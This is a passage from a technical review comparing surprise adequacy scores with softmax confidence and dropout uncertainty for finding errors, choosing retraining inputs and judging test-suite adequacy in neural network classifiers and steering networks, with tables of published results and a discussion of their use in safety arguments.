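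Experiments should also report results separately for ordinary, corrupted and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that, at a confidence of 0.95, a network is wrong on 5% of ordinary photographs and 20% of blurred ones. A score that detects only blur would then predict errors in a mixture of the two, although it would be useless within either group. The gain on the mixture is real, but its size depends on how many blurred photographs the experimenter included.

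## Choosing inputs for retraining

Developers can add newly labelled inputs to the training data and retrain the network. Choosing which inputs to label for this purpose is called active learning. A score that is mediocre at finding errors might still do well here, because the aim is to find inputs the network can learn from, and it learns very little from some errors.

### What an input can teach

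Suppose a digit classifier gives two digits a probability of 0.5 each, both for a clear 4 in an unfamiliar style and for a scrawl that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 4. Training on labelled examples of the new style could raise its accuracy on such images from about 50% to nearly 100%, but training on labelled scrawls cannot raise its accuracy on scrawls above 50%. Softmax confidence ranks the two images equally, whereas an ideal measure of unfamiliarity would rank the clear 4 first.

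Labels for ambiguous images help a network that has to report probabilities, but they do little for accuracy. In Weiss and colleagues' study, training on ambiguous digits made networks much better at picking out the two plausible classes, though the top prediction was still right only about half the time.

Choosing the inputs a network is least confident about wastes more labels when ambiguous inputs are more common. Only about 6% of the 300 most uncertain MNIST test images looked potentially ambiguous, so a developer who labelled all 300 would waste few labels. The waste could be much greater with ultrasound images, for example, if many of them contain too little information for an expert to decide.

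Choosing inputs by surprise can also waste labelling effort, because DSA and MDSA give high scores to images that have no correct label, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. It can miss useful inputs as well. It would leave out the dog images whose traces overlapped with those of cats, even though the network needs labelled dog images to learn the difference.

### Retraining on adversarial images

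Kim and colleagues claimed in 2018 that sampling inputs by surprise for retraining could improve accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%, but were more cautious in 2023, after a larger set of experiments. They preset a lower and an upper limit on surprise, divided the range between them into quarters, and drew 100 adversarial images at random from the lowest quarter, the lowest two, the lowest three or all four. They trained the network on these images for five more passes, measured its accuracy on the whole adversarial set, and repeated this 20 times. They expected wider ranges to work better because the images would be more diverse. The table shows some of their results for LSA.

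| Network and attack | Accuracy before | Lowest quarter | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 12.3% | 23.4% | 26.9% |
| MNIST, BIM-A | 0.9% | 96.1% | 96.2% |
| MNIST, BIM-B | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.9% |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 2.3% | 36.2% | 45.7% |
| CIFAR-100, BIM-A | 44.4% | 41.0% | 40.6% |

On MNIST, retraining with any 100 BIM-A adversarial images was effective. On CIFAR-100, retraining lowered accuracy on BIM-A images regardless of the range of surprise scores the images came from. A wider range helped most clearly against the Carlini and Wagner attack on CIFAR-10.

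Kim and colleagues report that the full range was best in 39 of 66 configurations. Their tables have no results for JSMA on CIFAR-100, which leaves 63 configurations, and the full range is best in 36 of those. That is still well above the roughly one quarter expected by chance, but the differences were mostly small and followed no consistent pattern. Kim and colleagues now caution against using surprise alone to guide retraining.

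The design is also a weak test of selection by surprise. Drawing at random from the full range ignores surprise, except that it leaves out any images beyond the preset limits. The experiment therefore suggests that excluding the more surprising images usually does slight harm. It can't show that choosing by surprise beats choosing at random, and it included no uncertainty score for comparison.

In explaining the results, Kim and colleagues argue that a high surprise score is necessary for an input to be useful in retraining but not sufficient, since other inputs may matter more. They seem right that it is not sufficient, but the dogs that looked like cats to the network are a counterexample to the claim that it is necessary.

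### Comparisons with uncertainty scores

Three studies compared surprise with uncertainty directly. Byun and colleagues selected 600 EMNIST digits, equal to 1% of the training set's size, added them to the training data, and retrained each of their four MNIST networks. The table gives percentage accuracy on EMNIST.

| Before retraining | Random selection | Softmax entropy | Dropout, 10 runs | Dropout, 100 runs | DSA, last layer | DSA, last two layers |
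|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.74 | 97.48 | 97.95 | 98.09 | 98.06 | 98.18 | 98.44 |
| 89.66 | 95.66 | 96.78 | 97.41 | 96.26 | 97.35 | 96.48 |
| 86.14 | 95.02 | 94.65 | 95.70 | 94.50 | 95.02 | 94.45 |
| 72.90 | 90.57 | 89.93 | 87.58 | 88.26 | 91.87 | 92.00 |

Most of the improvement came from adding any EMNIST digits at all. On the least accurate network, 600 random digits raised accuracy by almost 18 points, and the best choice of digits added less than 1.5 more.

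Last-layer DSA beat softmax entropy on all four networks, the best result for surprise in any of these studies. However, Byun and colleagues retrained each network only once per method because retraining takes a lot of computation, and they call the results preliminary. The two dropout columns give an idea of the noise: both methods estimate the same quantity and found errors almost equally well, yet their retrained networks differ by about 1.2 points in two of the four rows. DSA's lead over entropy is smaller than that on three networks and is 1.9 points on the least accurate one. When DSA is computed on the last two layers, it no longer beats entropy on two of the four networks.

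Byun and colleagues suggest that a well-designed network learns more from unusual cases, while a poor one learns more from typical cases. On the least accurate network, entropy and dropout did worse than random selection, which fits this suggestion, but DSA did better, which doesn't.

Ma and colleagues started with networks trained on 10,000 images and treated the rest of the original training set as unlabelled. In each round they added the 5,000 images that a score ranked highest and retrained from scratch, until no images were left. They averaged the results of three repetitions. According to the abstract, uncertainty scores improved accuracy up to twice as fast as random selection and other state-of-the-art metrics.

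The results section makes this claim only in comparison with random selection and neuron coverage. It ranks both surprise and uncertainty among the best methods and describes the differences between them as small. By the third round on CIFAR-10, for example, dropout variance had raised one network's accuracy by 8.4 points and the best coverage score by 6.9, out of a possible 10.4. Methods that combined dropout with softmax confidence led, but only by a small margin.

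All the candidates came from the original training set, so this experiment contained hardly any of the unfamiliar inputs that surprise scores are meant to find. Its results are therefore better evidence about filling in a small training set than about adapting a network to new conditions.

Weiss and Tonella ran the most careful comparison, again with 100 networks per task. They split each test set in two, selected inputs from one part for retraining and measured accuracy on the other. They selected 20% of the available inputs when all were nominal and 10% when corrupted inputs had doubled the set, to keep the number of added inputs the same. The table shows the results for the test sets with corrupted inputs. The last five columns give the gain in accuracy over random selection, in percentage points.

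| Test set | Accuracy before | Random selection | DSA | MDSA | LSA | Softmax confidence | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.68% | 95.52% | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.17% | 75.20% | 1.41 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.74% | 65.66% | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| IMDB reviews | 80.28% | 81.45% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

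Retraining on randomly selected inputs raised accuracy on all of these sets, so without that baseline even a useless score would have appeared to help. Selecting inputs by surprise or uncertainty barely helped on the nominal sets, where no score beat random selection by more than 0.15 points on images or 0.29 points on reviews.

DSA performs much closer to confidence at choosing inputs for retraining than at finding errors. On corrupted MNIST, it ranked errors far worse than confidence did, but their retraining gains differ by only 0.1 points. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DSA and the simple uncertainty scores, and the effect sizes were small.

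This result doesn't show that surprise scores in general help choose inputs for retraining. MDSA was about as good as DSA at ranking errors on corrupted MNIST and at detecting corrupted digits, yet it gained almost nothing over random selection on that set. If unfamiliarity alone made an input useful for retraining, MDSA should have done about as well as DSA. MDSA may have done worse because it picked many images with the same extreme corruption, which would teach the network much the same thing repeatedly, but the published averages don't show whether it did.

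### Equal gains and the missing overlap

DSA and confidence might have similar results because they select different but equally useful inputs. Alternatively, the gains might be too small for the experiment to show a difference between any of the methods.

The film reviews help test the second explanation. The four softmax scores rank inputs identically on a two-class task, so they should select the same reviews for retraining and produce the same gains, apart from randomness in training. Even averaged over 100 runs, their gains on nominal reviews ranged from 0.17 to 0.29 points. DSA's gain of 0.24 is near the middle of that range.

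On corrupted reviews, the four gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.38. DSA's 0.48 and MDSA's 0.47 are both higher, so surprise may have a real advantage, though only of a tenth of a percentage point over confidence. Replacing a word in a review can leave its verdict unclear. The network would learn little from labels for such reviews, which would hurt selection by confidence more than selection by surprise. Weiss and Tonella suggest only that the text task or its corruptions may be responsible.

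Noise of this size can't explain all the differences between methods on the corrupted images. DSA's gain exceeded MDSA's by 0.76 points on MNIST and 0.77 points on Fashion-MNIST, so the experiment could distinguish some methods. DSA and confidence therefore seem about equally useful on those two sets. On the nominal images, the gains are so small that near-ties are very weak evidence that the methods are equally useful.

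Counting the inputs that both scores select shows directly whether they choose different ones, which the gains from retraining alone don't show. If each score picks a tenth of the candidates, unrelated scores would share about 10% of their choices. An overlap of 90% would mean that the networks trained on nearly the same data, so equal gains would be expected and the activation traces would have added almost nothing. If the gains were equal with an overlap near 10%, quite different inputs would have been equally useful.

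A low overlap wouldn't prove that DSA and confidence select different kinds of input, since they could choose different photographs with the same blur. A better experiment would retrain one network on inputs that only DSA selected, another on inputs that only confidence selected, and a third on an equal mixture, with the same number of labels each time. If the mixture did best, each score would be selecting useful inputs that the other missed. Counting the ambiguous inputs in each selection would also show whether confidence wastes labels on them.

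None of these four research groups reports the overlap or analyses ambiguous inputs separately. But Weiss and Tonella released their trained networks and scores, so someone could probably measure the overlap without training more networks.

When choosing inputs by surprise or by softmax confidence improves the network equally, confidence is preferable because it takes less computation. As Kim and colleagues point out, every update to the network changes its activations, so a developer has to collect the training traces and prepare the surprise calculation again after each retraining. Softmax confidence needs only the new network's outputs for the candidate inputs.

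### Tasks without class probabilities

LSA and MDSA work for a network that predicts a steering angle, but softmax confidence and DSA don't, because they need classes. Kim and colleagues add that without class boundaries, a trace can be far from its nearest neighbour and still lie in a crowded region.

The fair comparison for these tasks is with another estimate of uncertainty. One such estimate is the variance of the network's answers over repeated runs with dropout. Three runs that give steering angles of 9, 10 and 11 degrees have a variance of 0.67, while three that give −10, 10 and 30 degrees have the same average but a variance of 267.

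Kim and colleagues retrained the Dave-2 steering network on images with altered lighting or black rectangles over part of the scene. Sampling from the full surprise range gave the lowest error in all six combinations of score and alteration. For altered lighting, retraining on images from the lowest quarter of LSA values reduced the mean squared error from 0.249 to 0.076, while retraining on images from the full range reduced it to 0.060. These results are more consistent than those for classifiers, but sampling from the full range is again nearly random selection. Kim and colleagues didn't test dropout or any other uncertainty estimate.

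Byun and colleagues used dropout but no surprise score on TaxiNet, a system that estimates a taxiing aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. They ran each image 100 times with dropout and ranked the images by the variance of the outputs. The area under the curve of errors found was 86% of an ideal ranking's on one network and 78% on another. One high-variance image showed an intersection where the centre line wasn't visible. As with an ambiguous digit, extra labels may not help if the image lacks the information needed for the answer.

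They then added 400 simulated images to the training data. For the simpler of the two networks, the share of acceptable predictions rose from 90.5% to 99.1% with random images and to between 99.6% and 99.7% with images chosen by dropout. For the other network, the share reached 99.86% with random images, and dropout's result was within 0.03 percentage points of that. These results give some support for using dropout to choose inputs for regression tasks, but neither study tested whether LSA or MDSA would choose better ones.

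## Consequences for judging whether a test suite is adequate

Kim and colleagues proposed surprise as an adequacy criterion, a rule for judging whether a test suite is thorough enough. Most experiments, however, test how well surprise scores sort single inputs. Weiss and colleagues list three ways people have used surprise: to assess test suites, to find inputs that the training data represent poorly, and to choose inputs for retraining. A score that is good for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

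### Ordering, warning and stopping

A tester who is deciding which inputs to label first needs the scores only to rank the inputs. Suppose a test set of 10,000 inputs contains 100 errors, and 80 of them are among the 575 inputs with the highest scores. The tester finds 80 errors by labelling those 575 inputs, but would find only about 6 by labelling 575 inputs chosen at random.

A supervisor that warns about inputs during operation also needs a threshold. With the threshold set to flag those same 575 inputs, the supervisor catches 80% of the errors, but 86% of its warnings are false alarms. A tester can easily accept that rate, but it is probably too high for a car that stops at the roadside after every warning. The threshold also has to keep working on future inputs, while a ranking only has to sort the inputs at hand.

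Weiss and Tonella recommend simple softmax scores for ordering inputs, but warn against trusting those scores blindly in other applications.

Deciding that a suite is thorough is a judgement about the whole set. A poor adequacy criterion can make people stop testing too early, which is worse than the wasted labels that result from a poor ranking. Even a score that ranks errors perfectly can be a poor adequacy criterion. A score that is 1 for every misclassified input and 0 for every other input would be ideal for ordering inputs and warning of errors. But if a tester divides its range into intervals and counts how many of them a suite reaches, every suite with at least one error and one correct prediction gets the same result, whether it exposes one error or fifty.

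### Calculating surprise coverage

To calculate surprise coverage, a tester chooses an upper limit U and a number of intervals n, and divides the range from 0 to U into n intervals of equal width. (LSA can be negative, so it may need a different lower limit.) The coverage of a suite X is then

SC(X) = (number of intervals that contain the score of at least one input in X) / n

Byun and colleagues summarize the reasoning behind surprise coverage by saying that a good test suite should bring out diverse and representative behaviour in the network, and that surprise can serve as a proxy for that diversity. Inputs above an upper limit of surprise add no coverage. The limit is meant to exclude inputs that are too surprising to be useful, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier.

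However, the formula doesn't specify the level above which an input is too surprising to be useful. Weiss and Tonella used 1,000 intervals and set the upper limit from the surprise values of the test data, and they assume a practitioner would do the same. No test input can then exceed the limit. If the test data include the traffic sign, its surprise value sets the top of the highest interval.

Taking the limit from the data can also make coverage fall as a suite grows. Ten images with DSA values of 0.1, 0.3 and so on up to 1.9 cover all ten intervals between 0 and 2. If the tester adds an image with a DSA of 20 and resets the limit to 20, each interval becomes 2 wide. The first ten images then share the lowest interval, and coverage drops from 100% to 20%. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test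 Set Size* that in conventional software, adding a test can never make a suite less adequate. Surprise coverage has this property only if the tester fixes the limit in advance.

Coverage depends just as much on the number of intervals. A suite of 300 images can cover at most 30% of 1,000 intervals, but it may well cover all of them if there are only 10. A claim of "80% surprise coverage" therefore means little unless it comes with the score, the layer, the limit and the number of intervals. It also applies only to one trained copy of the network, since retraining changes the scores.

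### Full coverage without a single error

Two small test suites for a digit classifier illustrate that coverage can be a poor guide to the errors a suite finds. Coverage for both is measured over ten intervals of DSA values from 0 to 2.

| Suite | DSA values | Coverage | Errors revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five misclassified digits | 0.42, 0.45, 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 | 10% | 5 |
| One digit with ten increasing amounts of noise | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, … 1.9 | 100% | 0 |

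By surprise coverage, the noisy digit makes a perfect suite and the five errors make a very poor one.

This isn't enough to refute the criterion. The ten noisy images do show that the network tolerates noise on that digit. An adequacy criterion is also supposed to measure how widely the tester looked, not what the tester found, and even a thorough suite will reveal few errors if the network is good. A fair evaluation would check whether, across many suites, those with higher coverage tend to reveal more of the existing faults.

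However, all ten images in the example show the same digit with the same kind of change, which exposes a weakness. Surprise coverage reduces each input to a single number, so a noisy image and an oddly written digit can fall into the same interval. If they do, adding one to a suite that already contains the other doesn't raise its coverage.

Testers of conventional software rely on code coverage partly because they assume that inputs that run the same code either all fail or all pass. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) argues that this assumption does not hold for neural networks. It seems especially doubtful for intervals of surprise. If the network misclassifies 10% of the inputs in an interval, a single input covers the interval but has only a 10% chance of revealing an error. The tester would need 29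 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

### Suites built for coverage

Weiss and Tonella's ordering experiments provide some indirect evidence about what a high-coverage suite contains. Every input reaches exactly one interval, so ranking inputs by their individual coverage would order them at random. Weiss and Tonella therefore used a greedy method, which repeatedly picks an input from an interval not yet reached. Once every occupied interval has an input, the criterion can't order the rest. The inputs picked by then are the smallest suite with the highest surprise coverage available.

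They describe this ordering as mildly worse than ordering by raw surprise, but the gap looks larger on ordinary MNIST digits, where it had an APFD of roughly 65%, compared with 92% for raw DSA.

We can estimate from the 65% how many of the errors the greedy suite contains. Suppose it picks m of the N inputs before coverage stops rising, that these include a share f of all the errors, and that the remaining inputs follow in arbitrary order. Then

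APFD ≈ ½ + ½(f − m/N)

An APFD of 0.65 implies that the greedy suite holds a fraction f of the errors equal to about 0.30 + m/N, where m is the size of the suite and N is the number of digits in the full test set. With 1,000 intervals and 10,000 digits, m/N is at most 0.10, so the greedy suite holds about 30% to 40% of the errors. A random suite of the same size would hold at most 10% on average.

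On this estimate, selection by surprise coverage finds clearly more errors than random selection, probably because most digits fall into the lower intervals, while the few very surprising digits are often alone in theirs. Taking one digit per interval therefore picks up most of the surprising digits and only a few of the ordinary ones. The gain would then come from the link between surprise and errors in single inputs, and the variety of the suite might contribute nothing.

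Softmax confidence does better still. The average error is at about position 180 in its ordering, so at least 82% of the errors are among the first 1,000 digits. A tester who took the 1,000 digits with the lowest confidence would collect at least twice as many errors as the greedy suite contains. But that selection would include hardly any ordinary digits, and Kim and colleagues want a suite that includes familiar inputs too.

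### Coverage of confidence intervals

The natural control is to calculate coverage in the same way from an uncertainty score, by dividing the score's range into intervals and counting how many a test suite reaches. Like surprise coverage, this measure rewards a suite for including inputs that range from easy to doubtful. If it predicts fault detection as well as surprise coverage does, activation traces add nothing to the judgement of a suite, and the tester doesn't need to compute them.

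Two scores can rank inputs identically and still give different coverage. Suppose three inputs have values of 1, 2 and 3 on one score and 1, 9 and 100 on another. If ten equal intervals run from 0 to the highest value, the first score reaches three of them and the second reaches only two. This is a serious problem for softmax confidence, because an accurate network gives most inputs a confidence close to 1, so most would fall in the lowest interval of uncertainty. An experimenter can make coverage depend only on the ranking by setting the interval limits so that each interval holds the same number of inputs from a separate reference set.

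A random number makes a useful second control. If each of n intervals holds an equal share of the inputs, a suite of s randomly chosen inputs covers on average

1 − (1 − 1/n)ˢ

With 1,000 intervals, the formula gives coverage of 9.5% for 100 inputs, 63% for 1,000 and 99.3% for 5,000. It holds for any score, including a number drawn at random for each input. Larger suites also reveal more faults, so in a comparison of suites of different sizes, coverage would appear to predict fault detection even if the score were meaningless.

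Both controls should include well-trained and poorly trained networks, because surprise coverage might outperform confidence coverage only on poorly trained ones, as Ma and colleagues' suggestion would imply.

### Why fixing the suite size isn't enough

The obvious remedy is to compare only suites of the same size, as researchers who study conventional software have often done. In one study that Chen and colleagues review, the correlation between code coverage and fault detection was moderate to strong when the researchers ignored suite size, and negligible to moderate when they fixed it. This drop does not necessarily mean that size explains most of the relationship and coverage explains little.

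Chen and colleagues reject that conclusion. They argue that suite size is not a confounding variable and that experimenters should not manipulate it directly. Large suites may find more faults because they cover more, but the correlation could change in the same way if coverage were irrelevant. They also object that developers don't aim to write a particular number of tests or choose tests at random from a pool.

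Fixing the suite size can also hide a strong relationship between adequacy and fault detection. In one of their examples, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect a fault. If each suite is a random 10% of those tests, 91% of the suites detect it. Because nearly all the suites detect the fault, the correlation between detection and a normally distributed adequacy measure can't exceed 0.56, however closely the two are related. A researcher who expects a strong relationship to give a correlation near 1 would underestimate its strength.

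Some of these objections are weaker for neural networks. Labels are expensive, so a tester who can afford 500 does have a target suite size. Counting tests is also more meaningful because each test is one image, whereas a conventional software test can check one function or an entire system.

The remaining difficulty is that random suites of equal size hardly differ in coverage. With 1,000 equally filled intervals, suites of 100 random inputs cover 95 intervals on average, and nearly all cover between 91 and 99. A correlation between coverage and faults across such suites is therefore based almost entirely on coverage between 9.1% and 9.9%, so it tells us little about suites deliberately built to have high coverage.

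### Surprise coverage and distinct faults

An experiment of this kind by Aghababaeyan and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on whether surprise coverage predicts fault detection. They tested LSA-based and DSA-based surprise coverage, along with several types of neuron coverage, on six combinations of network and image dataset.

They counted distinct faults instead of misclassified images. To estimate the faults, they described each misclassified image by its true label, its predicted label and 512 features from VGG-16, a network trained separately on ImageNet. They then used a clustering algorithm to group similar errors and counted each group as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per pair.

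They checked the groups by retraining two networks. For each of a network's ten largest groups, they added 85% of the group's images to the training data and tested on the other 15%. The retrained networks classified 67% and 69% of these held-out images correctly on average, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The groups therefore seem to correspond roughly to separate problems, although fixing one also helps somewhat with others.

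For each pair, they drew 60 random suites at each of five sizes and correlated the suites' coverage with the number of faults each revealed. They did the same for geometric diversity, which measures how much a suite's images differ from one another in their VGG-16 features. The table gives the rank correlations on four of the pairs, for suites of 200, 400 and 1,000 images in that order.

| Network and dataset | Surprise coverage, LSA | Surprise coverage, DSA | Geometric diversity |
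|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.04, 0.05, −0.05 | 0.18, −0.08, 0.24 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.29 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.12, 0.32, 0.19 | −0.10, 0.30, 0.08 | 0.26, 0.37, 0.35 |
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 0.23, 0.12, 0.16 | −0.21, 0.17, 0.06 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.29 |
| LeNet-4, Fashion-MNIST | 0.10, 0.09, 0.07 | −0.19, −0.14, 0.08 | 0.32, 0.26, 0.28 |

Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that coverage doesn't correlate with faults. That seems a fair description of the DSA results, since the correlations are positive about as often as one would expect by chance. It may be slightly too strong for LSA, whose correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of these four pairs with the five suite sizes. That would be very unlikely if there were no relationship, though most of the correlations were small.

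The experiment could easily have missed a weak relationship. With 60 suites, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±0.25 about one time in twenty. If the true correlation were 0.2, a single comparison would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time. The suites were also random and of equal size, so they probably differed little in surprise coverage, which would make a relationship harder to detect.

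This may explain why surprise coverage looks worse in the results than in the estimate from Weiss and Tonella's MNIST experiment. The greedy suite in that experiment had the highest coverage available, so it differed from a random suite far more than random suites differ from one another. APFD also doesn't group errors by cause, so the greedy suite could have contained many errors with the same few causes.

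Geometric diversity did better, but a correlation of about 0.3 is still weak. It may also have had an advantage, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues used the same VGG-16 features to measure diversity and to define the faults. They checked for a related problem by clustering all the test images of two datasets, including those the network classified correctly. Suites that covered more of these clusters didn't reveal significantly more faults. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because the diversity measure and the fault definition still share the same features. The MNIST networks also had unusually low accuracies of 88% and 85%, so their faults may not resemble those of a well-trained network.

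Even so, surprise coverage has yet to match geometric diversity. A tester can compute geometric diversity without running the network under test, because it uses neither that network's activations nor its outputs. The experiment didn't include coverage of confidence intervals, so it doesn't show whether surprise coverage would beat that control.

Many earlier experiments used adversarial images, which can make coverage look more useful than it is. Replacing a tenth of a suite with adversarial images adds both errors and unusual activations, so errors and coverage rise together. Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite studies that found a positive correlation between coverage and errors when the suites contained adversarial images, but no significant correlation when they contained only natural images.

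### A fairer experiment

Chen and colleagues ask whether choosing tests by a criterion finds more faults than choosing the same number at random. To test this for surprise coverage, an experimenter could build one suite greedily by DSA coverage, one by confidence coverage, one by geometric diversity and one at random. After adding each image, the experimenter would record how many distinct faults the suite had revealed. This compares the criteria at every suite size without relying on small differences between random suites, and it matches how testers would use an adequacy criterion.

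*ADEPT*, published in 2026, makes such an experiment easier by running neuron coverage, LSA, DSA, boundary coverage and several other criteria through one command-line program. It was written because most criteria existed only as separate research prototypes, some without working code. Boundary coverage measures how a suite's inputs are spread around the network's decision boundaries, so it is probably closer to confidence coverage than the surprise scores are. The program also accepts new criteria as plug-in modules, and a module for confidence coverage would be simple to write.

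*ADEPT* can also calculate a mutation score, another way to count faults. The program makes many altered copies of a network, called mutants, and reports the share that the test suite distinguishes from the original. An experimenter could check whether suites with higher surprise coverage expose more mutants. Mutants are artificial faults, but the experimenter knows their total number, which nobody knows for a network's real faults.

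The paper that introduces *ADEPT* describes the software and doesn't report an experiment on fault detection. Including LSA and DSA in a 2026 tool makes them easier to use, but it isn't evidence that they work. Some of this convenience is also a drawback, because the program automatically selects a layer for the surprise scores if the user doesn't name one, and the choice of layer can change the results a lot.

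The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* reviewed 89 papers on coverage and lists the correlation between structural coverage and testing objectives as an open challenge. That correlation is a basic premise of much of this research, which assumes that a suite with more coverage is more likely to uncover errors. Results for one objective also may not hold for another. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) concerns robustness, or how well a network withstands changes to its inputs, and a suite that is poor at measuring robustness could still be good at finding ordinary errors.

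### Use in safety arguments

A safety argument is a case, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Test results are part of that evidence, and surprise scores can support some claims about those results but not others.

Softmax confidence can support a claim about how carefully a team searched for errors. For example, the team might report that it collected 10,000 images from operation, labelled the 1,000 on which the network was least confident, and found 120 errors. With a labelled random sample, it could also report how far the error rate falls when a supervisor rejects every prediction with a confidence below, say, 0.8. Both claims apply only to images like those in the sample. High confidence can't show that the network is right about a new kind of object.

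Surprise scores are better suited to revealing gaps in a test suite. Suppose the highest DSA in the suite is 0.9, but 2,000 of 100,000 images recorded in operation have a DSA above 1.2. These images affect the network's activations in a way that no test input did, so the developer should label some of them before claiming that the suite represents real use. Confidence might not reveal this gap, since the network could be confident about all 2,000.

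If images from operation have DSA values in an interval that the suite doesn't cover, that is a good reason to keep testing. Finding no such interval is much weaker evidence that the suite is adequate, and doesn't justify ending the tests. The images from operation might include a new class that the network maps onto familiar activations. They might also be unusual in a different way from the test images but have similar scores.

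Surprise coverage also can't support a claim about the error rate, because that requires a random sample of the inputs that the system will receive. If the system makes no errors on 300 randomly sampled images, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. For ten images, the limit is 26%. The ten images of the noisy digit with 100% surprise coverage don't justify even that limit, because they aren't a random sample from real use. A suite chosen for high surprise or low confidence usually contains more errors than a random sample would, so its raw error rate is too high unless the tester corrects for how likely each input was to be chosen, as DeepEST does.

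The network's error rate is still not the system's error rate because, as Weiss and Tonella note, the software around a network can sometimes compensate for a wrong prediction. A car might misread one video frame and correct itself on the next. Anyone making a safety argument therefore has to establish separately which errors are dangerous. Neither surprise nor confidence measures this, because neither distinguishes a harmless confusion between two kinds of van from a failure to see a pedestrian.

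Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that coverage criteria need access to a network's internals or its training data, which testers often lack when another company owns the model. An assessor who can't obtain the training traces can't recalculate surprise coverage, and has to accept the developer's choice of layer, upper limit and number of intervals. To check a claim about confidence, the assessor needs only the test inputs, their labels and the network's output probabilities.
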